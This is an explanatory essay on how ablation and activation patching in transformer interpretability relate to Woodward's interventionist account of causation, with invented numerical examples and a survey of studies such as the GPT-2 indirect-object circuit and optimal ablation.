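# Difference-making causation and the attribution of model behaviour to internal components

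## How researchers attribute an output to parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal parts. Much of it relies on experiments in which a researcher disables or overwrites one part of a network, runs the network again and compares the new output with the old. If the output changes a lot, the researcher concludes that the part was responsible for the original output.

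Attributing an output to part of a network is a claim about causes. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a cause is something one could change to change its effect. C. Kenneth Waters distinguishes causes that could make a difference from causes that do make one within a given set of cases. How an experiment that overwrites values inside a network bears on either idea depends on which values the researcher overwrites, what replaces them, and which inputs the network is given.

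### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called logits, and a fixed formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities.

Between the input and the logits, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the text. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it as a shared memory that the network updates layer by layer. Each layer makes two additions:

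stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, extracts some information from their streams, and adds the weighted mix to the stream at that position. A head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer then works on each position separately. It computes a large set of intermediate numbers from the stream, passes each through a nonlinear function, and converts the results back into a vector. Each intermediate number belongs to one neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits.

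A component is any part of the network that a researcher can overwrite separately: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a direction in activation space (a particular weighted combination of many numbers). Its activation is the value it takes while the network processes one input. Directions are popular because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers find them by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of features.

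Since the layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and one term for each head and each MLP layer. A head can raise or lower a logit directly through its own term, or indirectly by changing the input to every later component.

### Reading and overwriting activations

A network's computation is arithmetic on stored numbers, so running it twice with the same weights and input produces the same activations, up to rounding. Randomness normally enters only afterwards, when software samples the next token from the output probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can record any activation, stop the computation at any point, substitute other numbers and run the rest of the network from there. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several software libraries for doing this, including TransformerLens and NNsight.

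Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can run the same sentence through a network under as many different interventions as desired. A doctor who gives a patient one drug, by contrast, never learns what another drug would have done for the same patient at the same moment. When researchers experiment on a network this way, the doubt is usually about what the result means rather than what happened.

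### Ablation and patching, step by step

Researchers commonly use pairs of prompts such as "The manager", which should be followed by "is" rather than "are", and "The managers", which should be followed by "are". For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes a test with "The author" and "The authors". Researchers usually measure the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A difference of 0 means that the network assigns the two words equal probability, and a difference of 3 means that "is" is about twenty times as probable as "are".

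Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives because it cancels out effects that raise both verbs' scores equally and registers small effects even when the network's first choice stays the same. They also warn that when a run starts out strongly in favour of the wrong answer, a change that merely damages the network can pull the difference towards zero, which looks like an improvement.

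Suppose that one attention head, H, carries some of the information about whether the subject is singular, and that nothing else in the network reacts to a change in H. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | From H | From everything else | "is" minus "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager", untouched | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| "The managers", untouched | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| "The manager", H set to zero | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
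| "The manager", H set to its average | +0.25 | +1.0 | +1.25 |
| "The manager", H from a random prompt, "The old bridge" | +1.8 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| "The manager", H from "The managers" | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| "The managers", H from "The manager" | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows are ablations, which replace H's activation with an uninformative value. Zero ablation is the crudest, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and later components may depend on H's usual level as a kind of constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results, and they used mean ablation instead. The average keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes whatever varies. Resample ablation uses H's activation on another randomly chosen input, so the value is one that H really takes, but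 the result depends on which input is drawn. "The old bridge" is also singular, so almost nothing changes, whereas a plural subject would have produced a large drop. Researchers therefore average over many draws.

The last two rows are patching, also called an interchange intervention, in which the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the one respect under study.
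2. Run the network on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite the chosen component with its saved activation.
4. Let the later components compute as usual, and record the logit difference.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Noising puts an activation from the altered input into a normal run. With "The manager" as the normal prompt, noising H moves the difference from +3.0 to −0.5, and the network now slightly prefers "The manager are". Denoising puts the normal activation into the altered run. It moves the difference from −2.5 to +1.0, so the network prefers "The managers is". (Many papers call the two inputs "clean" and "corrupted".)

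In this example, both patches shift the difference by 3.5 only because the contributions add up. Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a later component works only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, because B still carries the wrong signal. If the later component needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising just one leaves it intact. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Denoising a late component can be enough to restore the behaviour, because its normal activation already reflects the computation of earlier components.

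These readings are now routine. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for networks that score other models' answers, lists noising under "necessity" and denoising under "sufficiency". It offers zero ablation for cases without a second prompt, but includes a warning that zeros push a network outside its normal range of activations. It is a further question whether such an operation is a proper intervention in Woodward's sense.

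The choice of the pair of prompts matters as much as the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that handle the language. Patching misses any component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if the network needs it. Ablation has the opposite problem, because it can pick out components that have little to do with the general behaviour being studied. Mueller and colleagues note that removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the score of "is" after "The dog", although the neuron has little to do with grammar in general.

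Real networks contain components rather like H. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They patched activations from normal runs into altered ones and measured the effect on the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have". One head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its output varied mainly along a single direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. Adding the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones changed the predicted Spanish verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse.

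Later work suggests that a model can encode grammatical number asymmetrically rather than as a simple two-way signal. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a very small model. Removing "plural" features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, while the "singular" features were less effective. Results were similar on two larger models. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular largely as the absence of a mark. Removing number information from such a network would therefore push the output towards the singular rather than have a neutral effect.

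### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of the method concerns the unfinished sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In this early work, Wang and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small produces that word. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and they described it as orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. The task is still used as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

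Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of them, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They traced the model's version of this procedure backwards from the logits by path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections and leaves its other effects alone. The result was a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. It had 26 heads of seven kinds:

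- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on the position of the repeated name.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Induction heads use that copied information at the second "John", and supply the same kind of signal as the duplicate token heads by another route.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John".
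- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. There are three of them.
- Negative name mover heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads do little of this work normally, and take it over when a researcher removes the name movers.

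The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the activations of all other heads with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but remove the information about which name occurred twice. With this change, the model kept 87 percent of its original logit difference. The researchers left the MLP layers unchanged, so the 26 heads did not produce this result on their own. Removing any one MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of them together left the model unable to perform the task.

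### Where the methods came from

Researchers were disabling parts of neural networks in the 1980s. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, recount that these early researchers removed units at random and found that performance declined gradually. Later researchers targeted particular units whose function they thought they knew, much as a biologist knocks out a gene.

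The current practice took shape in 2020, when Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. The method comes from statistics, where it separates the routes by which a treatment works. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in this example. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect of changing the word as the second ratio divided by the first, minus one, which was about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has under "man", a procedure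 also called patching. In a related test on GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

Causal tracing followed in 2022, when Meng, Bau and colleagues asked in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, then with the same noise but a single internal state restored to its normal value. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The work on indirect objects appeared later that year, and with it the search for whole circuits became a research programme.

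Surveys from 2026 treat these techniques as established tools and differ mainly in the purpose they assign to them. Mueller and colleagues define the field in causal terms, as the effort to extract graphs showing which internal computations carry an input's influence to the output. Zhang and colleagues take a more practical view and separate localizing, which finds the components behind a behaviour, from steering, which changes those components to get a different behaviour.

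Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the working rule that a patched activation counts as causally responsible for a prediction if patching it shifts the prediction. For example, they ran a sound-classifying transformer on a recording of rain, but replaced the activation of its first feed-forward module with the one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's prediction changed. The same thing happened when they patched only the second module, or only the third.

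The working rule can fail to show which part an output is due to, even in a very small network. Suppose a network with three parts, A, B and C, outputs 10, but outputs 0 if any one part is removed while the other two keep running. By the rule, each part accounts for the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 30 even though the network only produced 10.

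## Woodward's account: a cause is something one could change to change the effect

Under Woodward's theory, each of the network's three parts, A, B and C, is a cause of the output of 10, because changing any one of them would change the output. The theory does not divide the 10 among them. Woodward set it out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), building on an idea already common among experimenters, that causes can be manipulated to control their effects. Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell wrote in an influential 1979 text on experimental design: "Causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary."

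Woodward treats causal claims as relations between variables, which are properties or quantities that can take at least two values. The claim that aspirin relieves headaches relates one variable, whether a person takes aspirin, to another, whether the headache goes away. His basic definition runs roughly as follows:

X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, in some background circumstances.

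For X to be a cause, at least one change to X must change the effect, but not every change has to. If one aspirin relieves a headache and a second does nothing more, aspirin is still a cause of the relief. The definition concerns what would happen if X changed, so X can be a cause even if nobody ever changes it.

### What counts as an intervention

Some earlier philosophers tied causation to free human action. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses a barometer as a counterexample. Low air pressure makes a barometer's reading fall and also brings storms, so low readings tend to precede storms. Suppose an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer's needle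 to match it. Low readings will still tend to precede storms, although the barometer has no effect on the weather. This happens because the experimenter's choice, though free, depends on the air pressure, which causes the storms.

Woodward therefore defines an intervention by its causal properties. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote his definition, which has four conditions. A variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

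1. I causes X.
2. For certain values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

An intervention on X occurs when I takes one of these values and thereby gives X a definite value.

In the barometer case, X is the reading and Y is whether a storm follows. An experimenter tosses a coin each morning and forces the needle to "low" after heads and to "high" after tails. The coin determines the reading (condition 1), and the needle no longer responds to the air pressure (condition 2). The coin can affect the weather only through the needle, if at all (condition 3), and it lands heads equally often in high and low pressure (condition 4). The toss is therefore an intervention on the reading with respect to storms.

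Suppose, for example, that the pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, that storms follow on 16 of those days and on 4 of the other 80, and that the undisturbed barometer tracks the pressure perfectly.

| | Storms after "low" | Storms after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone only reads the barometer | 80% | 5% |
| The coin sets the barometer | 20% | 20% |
| An intervention sets the air pressure | 80% | 5% |

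In the second row, the storm rate is the same after either reading, so the reading does not cause storms. In the third row, which assumes that nothing else affects both pressure and storms, the storm rate changes with the pressure, so pressure does cause storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference between the first two rows with a "do" operator. The probability of a storm is 0.8 given a low reading but 0.2 given do(low reading).

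The conditions also explain why some manipulations give misleading results. Lowering the air pressure across the whole region would change the barometer reading and bring storms, but it violates condition 3 because it affects the weather without going through the barometer. A drug trial violates the same condition if patients recover because they know they are receiving treatment. The experimenter who looked up the pressure before setting the needle violated condition 4. The encyclopedia entry replaces condition 4 with two causal conditions. The intervention I must not have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must leave the values of Y's other causes unchanged, except for those on the path through X.

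Interventions can also distinguish causal structures that produce identical data. Suppose that measurements of three quantities fit these equations, in which U and V stand for unmeasured influences:

Y = 2X + U

Z = 3X + 4Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 11X + (4U + V). Replacing the second equation with this one leaves the implied correlations among X, Y and Z unchanged, but changes what the pair implies about an intervention on Y. Raising Y by 1 raises Z by 4 according to the original pair, but leaves Z the same according to the new pair. For Woodward, the correct causal description is the one that accurately predicts what would happen under the intervention.

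The size of an effect is a difference between two interventions:

effect of changing X from x′ to x = (Y when an intervention sets X to x) − (Y when an intervention sets X to x′)

The other causes of Y are the background for both terms. The background makes no difference to the effect when contributions add up, as they did for the attention head H, but it does in the network with A, B and C. There, removing A lowers the output by 10 if B and C are working and by nothing if B is already gone, assuming that the output stays at 0 when two parts are missing.

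An intervention does not require a human agent under these conditions. A natural process can be one if it has the right causal relations, and scientists call some such cases natural experiments. An intervention need not be physically possible either. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any real process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also affect the tides directly and so not count as an intervention. Woodward still counts the causal claim as true because Newtonian theory determines what would happen to the tides if only the moon's pull changed. He does, however, require the change to make sense. Nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a lizard, so he doubts that being a raven is a proper cause of being black, and would look instead for the genes and chemical pathways that produce the colour.

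### Total, direct and contributing causes

The basic definition runs into trouble when X affects Y by two paths that cancel. Suppose that X acts on Y both directly and through a third variable, Z:

Z = 2X

Y = 3Z − 6X

Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, which adds 6 to Y, while the direct path from X to Y subtracts 6. Intervening on X alone therefore never changes Y, even though X seems to affect Y along both paths. In a roughly similar way, exercise warms the body directly but also makes it sweat, which cools it, so its temperature may hardly change.

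Woodward deals with such cases by distinguishing three kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. X is not a total cause of Y in the example. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. In the example, raising X by 1 while Z is held at 0 lowers Y by 6, so X is a direct cause of Y.

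X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain stay fixed. The second requirement is there because a chain of causes does not always transmit a change. A heater's dial may change the temperature of a room from 18 to 21 degrees, and the temperature of the room may control a fire alarm that goes off above 60. Each link is causal, but turning the dial never sets off the alarm, so the dial is not a cause of the alarm at all. (When the only other path is a direct one, with no variable on it to hold fixed, Woodward asks only that some intervention on X would change Y for some values of the other variables. By that rule, X in the equations above is a contributing cause of Y through Z as well.)

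The distinction matters for experiments on networks because a head's direct and indirect effects on a logit can cancel. Overwriting the head's output and letting the rest of the network respond measures the total effect, which may be close to zero if they do. Path patching measures the contribution along particular connections.

### Invariance

A causal generalization must still hold under at least some interventions on the supposed cause. Woodward calls this property invariance. Van der Galiën's 2018 thesis *Making Things Happen*, named after Woodward's book, applies it to the barometer. "If the reading falls, a storm will follow" is reliable when nobody interferes with the instrument, but it fails when someone forces the needle down, so it is not a causal generalization.

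Invariance comes in degrees. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, but only up to a point, and a heavy enough weight deforms it permanently. The rule is still causal because it holds for a range of interventions on the weight. Woodward prefers invariance to the older idea that causal explanation depends on laws of nature, since few everyday or biological causal relations hold without exception. A relation is causal if and only if it has some invariance, and more invariance makes it more useful for explanation and control.

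Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, distinguishes two ways a relation can be stable. It can hold across different values of its own variables, as the spring's does, or across changes in the environment. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward 2006) examines the second kind of stability. When Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle breaks, the link between impact and breakage would also have held ten feet to the right, a minute later, or in a different wind. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on the scratch, as it did on Suzy's throw, but this dependence would have vanished if Billy had stayed at home or made no promise. Woodward calls the dependence on the scratch sensitive, and argues that people tend to find such causal claims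 odd or defective even when they are true.

Sensitivity can also change how we should understand a true causal claim. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a woman, Samantha, whose genes affect whether she can read, but only because she lives in a racist society. An intervention on her genes would change her literacy, so the genes are a cause. But the connection would disappear without racism, and anyone told only that her genes affect her literacy would want to know that.

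### The causes of a single event

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about kinds of event. "Jones's smoking caused his lung cancer" is about a single case, and the first claim can be true while the second is false, for instance if Jones's cancer came from asbestos. Woodward's definitions of total, direct and contributing cause are for claims of the first sort. He gives a separate test for the second, which asks whether X's having the value x caused Y to have the value y:

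1. X and Y must really have had the values x and y.
2. Choose a causal path from X to Y, and use interventions to hold Y's direct causes off that path at permitted values. A combination of values is permitted if adopting it, with X still at x, would leave Y at y.
3. Ask whether some intervention on X would now change Y. If the answer is yes for at least one path and one permitted combination, X's having the value x was a cause of Y's having the value y.

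The test always allows one to hold the other variables at their actual values, and this is often enough. The encyclopedia entry describes a gunman who shoots and kills a victim while a second gunman stands by, ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died even without the first shot, so a simple comparison suggests that the shot made no difference. But if one holds fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot, the victim survives without the first shot, and the test correctly identifies that shot as a cause.

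Other cases require holding a variable at a value it did not actually take. If two gunmen shoot at once and either bullet would have killed, holding the second shot fixed at its actual value leaves the victim dead whatever the first gunman does. But the value "does not shoot" is also permitted for the second gunman, because the first bullet would have killed the victim anyway. Without the second shot, the death depends on the first. The same reasoning applies to the second shot, so both shots are causes. Woodward points out in his 2006 paper that this strategy assumes the first cause acts in the same way whether or not the second is present. The assumption is safe for bullets, but it can be wrong in a system whose parts adjust to one another.

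### Comparison with Lewis

The best-known rival theory, David Lewis's, also defines causation by what would have happened. In its early form, an event e depends on an event c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred. c causes e if a chain of such dependence connects them. To judge what would have happened without c, Lewis considers the possible world most similar to ours in which c is absent. The most important criterion for similarity is avoiding widespread violations of natural law, followed by matching the facts exactly over a large stretch of space and time, and then avoiding small, local violations ("small miracles"). A small miracle partly plays the role of Woodward's intervention, because it removes c without altering the history that led up to it.

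The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives a case where Woodward's and Lewis's accounts disagree. Suppose that C causes E directly and also by a hundred indirect routes, each with its own intermediate event. On Woodward's account, E would still have occurred if none of the intermediate events had, because interventions remove those events and leave C to act directly. On Lewis's account, keeping C would take a separate miracle to break each of the hundred routes, whereas removing C takes only one. With enough routes, the world without C is therefore more similar to the actual world, and E does not occur in it. Woodward's answer is more natural, and any theory needs to get such cases right to pick out direct causes.

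Hall, who finds Woodward's criticism of Lewis devastating, recommends a simpler procedure based on a proposal by Tim Maudlin. One takes the complete physical state of the world at the time of c, changes only the small region where c occurs, and lets the result evolve under the laws of nature. Hall would remove an event by returning the region to a default state, so that without her throw, Suzy is simply standing there. Ablation works in much the same way, although a network has no equally obvious default state.

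### The match and the oxygen

When someone starts a fire by striking a match, an intervention on either the match or the oxygen in the room would have prevented the fire, so both are causes. The definition does not yet give a reason to cite the match rather than the oxygen. Lewis thought that philosophy should not try to give one, and dismissed singling out one cause among many as "invidious discrimination".

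In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward treats the choice as a separate judgement, made once the relevant factors are known, and rejects Lewis's view that it is arbitrary. In experiments where an outcome needs two factors together, people favour the more unusual one, for example blaming a fire on lightning rather than on dry leaves. Woodward avoids the oxygen example because Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick found in 1991 that people do not call a factor a cause at all if it is always present. Waters's distinction between potential and actual difference makers similarly depends on the variation found in a given set of cases.

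The basic definition also does not distinguish causes by how finely they control their effects. A switch and a dimmer are both causes of the light in a room, but only the dimmer can produce many levels of brightness.

### The charge of circularity

Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, and interventions in terms of causation. Critics have long objected that theories of this kind are circular, since manipulating something means causing it to change. The encyclopedia entry states that the definition relies on causation even more than this objection claims, because an intervention has to meet several other causal conditions besides changing X. Woodward accepts that he cannot reduce causation to something else.

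Woodward replies that the circularity is harmless. To establish that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, one needs to know that I causes X, that it has no other route to Y, and that it is independent of Y's other causes. One can know all this without knowing whether X causes Y. The coin-tossing experimenter, for example, could check all four conditions without any view on whether barometers cause storms. The definition is also not empty, because it conflicts with other theories of causation. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, Woodward counts the failure as a cause because watering would have saved the plant. The failure is not a cause under theories that require a physical process to carry energy or momentum from cause to effect.

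Baumgartner and Drouet give another form of the objection. To justify the belief that I causes X, as the first condition requires, one must show that some intervention on I would change X, by Woodward's definition. That intervention needs its own variable, which must cause I, and so on without end. Yet everyone agrees that a coin toss in a randomized drug trial is a proper intervention on who receives the drug. They conclude that this confidence must rest on some other understanding of causation. For example, it could be based on probabilities, because the toss comes before the treatment, is correlated with it, and is unrelated to recovery once one takes the treatment into account.

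This is a good argument against using Woodward's definition as the only source of causal knowledge, but a weaker one against the definition as an account of what causal claims mean. Woodward allows that purely observational evidence can support a causal claim, but holds that the claim is still about what would happen under an intervention. His account fails to reduce causation, but *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of theories based on laws, probabilities, causal powers, counterfactuals, interventions and physical processes, finds that none of them provides a complete reduction.

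### The choice of variables

Michael Strevens raised a different objection in 2007, that Woodward's account makes causation relative to a point of view. The definitions of direct and contributing cause in *Making Things Happen* refer to a set of variables that someone has to choose. In the example with cancelling paths, an investigator who doesn't know about Z and considers only X and Y will find that no intervention on X changes Y, and will conclude that X is not a cause of Y. If the investigator adds Z to the set, X counts as a cause, although nothing in the world has changed.

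Woodward responded in 2008 by separating direct causes from contributing causes. Whether a cause is direct depends on the variables in the description. If X affects Z only through Y, then X is a direct cause of Z in a description that omits Y and an indirect cause in one that includes it. This seems harmless, since "direct" only means that the description contains nothing in between. But X is a contributing cause if it meets the definition relative to some set of variables, known or unknown, regardless of which variables anyone chooses. The investigator who omitted Z was therefore wrong about X. Kevin McCain defends Woodward against Strevens in *Interventionism Defended*, and notes that adding variables makes an account of a phenomenon more detailed without changing the phenomenon.

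The reply keeps causal claims objective, but it makes them harder to rule out. To show that X does not cause Y, one must now show that no further variable would reveal a connection, and no experiment on a fixed set of variables can do that. Positive claims also become less useful, because an investigator could know that X is a contributing cause of Y without knowing about Z, and so without knowing how to use X to change Y.

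Woodward's book also leaves open how to choose variables well. Hall suggests dividing a system into distinct parts and giving each part a variable for its state at each relevant time. He admits that this works better for a machine with separate components than for water flowing down rapids, where many divisions are equally good. A neural network can also be divided in several ways, and the choice can change what counts as a cause. If one neuron in an MLP layer raises a logit by as much as another lowers it, and nothing else in the layer affects the logit, then setting either neuron to zero changes the logit, but setting the whole layer to zero does not.

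## When ablating or patching counts as an intervention

Once a researcher has divided a network into components, overwriting one of them looks like a textbook intervention, and the researcher can use Woodward's four conditions to check whether it is. For the attention head H from the earlier example, X is H's activation and Y is the logit difference between "is" and "are". The intervention variable I is the instruction in the researcher's code that either leaves H alone or sets its activation to a stated value.

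### The four conditions

The instruction changes the activation, so I causes X. It also cuts H off from its inputs, as the second condition requires, because the software replaces the value that H computed with another. Adding random noise to an activation, or adding a direction to it as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did with Spanish verbs, fails this condition because the original value remains in the sum, so the component still responds to its inputs. These experiments can provide evidence about causes, but they are not interventions in the strict sense.

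Third, the instruction must affect the output only through H. Earlier layers don't change, and neither do the other heads in the same layer, which run in parallel with H, so any later changes result from the change to H.

Setting a component to zero may disrupt later steps, such as the normalization that rescales the residual stream. This makes the result harder to interpret, but the disruption is still an effect of the component, because those steps lie between the component and the output. *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, a documentation page for a set of interpretability tests, mistakenly calls this a confounding path, which would have to bypass the component. The page also recommends adding increasing amounts of noise, and takes a smooth decline in performance as a sign of a sound causal relation. But added noise fails the second condition, and Woodward does not require smoothness, since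 a light switch causes the light to come on even though pushing it halfway does nothing.

The third condition can fail if the researcher takes X to be the information H carries about number, rather than H's activation. Suppose that H also carries information about whether the subject is a person. Patching H from a prompt about several bridges into one about a manager changes both kinds of information, and either change might affect the verb. The patch is therefore an intervention on H's activation, but not on the information about number. Pairs such as "The manager" and "The managers" reduce this problem because they differ in little besides number.

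The fourth condition requires I to be independent of Y's other causes. Researchers can meet it by running every prompt both with and without the overwrite, so that the other causes start out the same. Comparisons across prompts need more care because an activation from a matched prompt reflects wording that the two prompts share, so the inserted value is correlated with the rest of the input.

### Are attention weights an exception?

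Ordinary ablation and patching therefore meet Woodward's conditions, at least for claims about activations. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) used Woodward's theory to reach the opposite conclusion about attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a head takes from each token. In the 2019 experiments they discussed, Jain and Wallace shuffled a network's attention weights, or searched for very different ones, and found that its predictions often stayed the same. Serrano and Smith set many weights to zero, sometimes more than 90 percent of them, with similar results.

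Grimsley and colleagues argued that these manipulations were not "surgical", because a surgical intervention has to hold all other variables fixed. They gave the example of a variable D that affects an outcome only through several intermediate variables. Changing D while holding those variables fixed does not change the outcome, so they concluded that no surgical intervention could explain the relationship. Since deep networks are full of such chains, they also concluded that attention weights could not provide causal explanations.

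This standard is stricter than Woodward's. His conditions allow the variables between X and Y to change, and he holds them fixed only when testing whether X is a direct cause. By the stricter standard, pressing a doorbell would not cause it to ring, because the current in the wire has to change too. Overwriting attention weights breaks the dependence on earlier layers that Grimsley and colleagues emphasized, and it leaves those layers unchanged.

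Wiegreffe and Pinter give a better reason for caution in their reply to Jain and Wallace, which Grimsley and colleagues endorse. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that a researcher invents may be unlike any that the rest of the network has received. A head's weights at a given position also normally add up to 1, so setting one to zero either changes the total or raises the others. Both concerns are about the choice of replacement value, and they apply to today's methods too. The argument about surgery does not apply to these methods, because a test for a total effect does not need to hold later layers fixed.

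The 2019 results also do not show that attention weights have no effect, because under Woodward's definition the weights count as a cause if even one change to them would alter the output.

### Lost information and misleading replacements

An effect is a difference between two settings of X, so a claim about "the effect of removing a component" is incomplete unless it states what replaces the component's activation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can impair the network. In "deletion", the network loses information about the current input. In "spoofing", the replacement misleads the rest of the network, either by making it process the input as if it were a different one or by conflicting with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

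Suppose that a component's activation is 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and that the network's output is this activation minus 10. The output is therefore 0 or 2. The table measures damage by the average squared change in the output:

| Replacement | Output | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 122 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 2 | 2 |
| Average (11) | 1 | 1 |

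Each replacement removes all of the component's information about the current input. Losing that information therefore accounts for at most 1 point of damage, and the other 121 points under zero ablation come from a value that the network never normally receives.

Li and Janson propose replacing the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

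Here L measures the difference between two outputs, and the average is over the task's inputs. In the example, a* is 11, the same as the component's average value, but the two can differ in a network with nonlinear steps. Li and Janson find a* by starting at the component's average value and adjusting it by gradient descent.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proves that replacing a component's output with a*, the constant that minimises the model's average loss, does no more damage on average than any other replacement that is independent of the current input. Resample ablation, for instance, uses the component's output on a randomly chosen input, so the constant varies between runs. Each of these constants does at least as much damage on average as a*, so resample ablation does too. Any extra damage must be due to spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later parts of the model,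 since a* also carries no information about the current input.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, for the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of components also agreed best with the ranking from patching in matched prompts with different names (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation). Li and Janson report that the method also finds smaller circuits whose output is closer to the full model's.

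Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how well a network could do without a component's information. But a*, the constant that replaces the component's output, may still give the network somewhat misleading information, as Li and Janson acknowledge, and the component may never take that value. Optimal ablation also does not show what would happen if the component took another of its usual values, which patching tests.

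### How results change with the method

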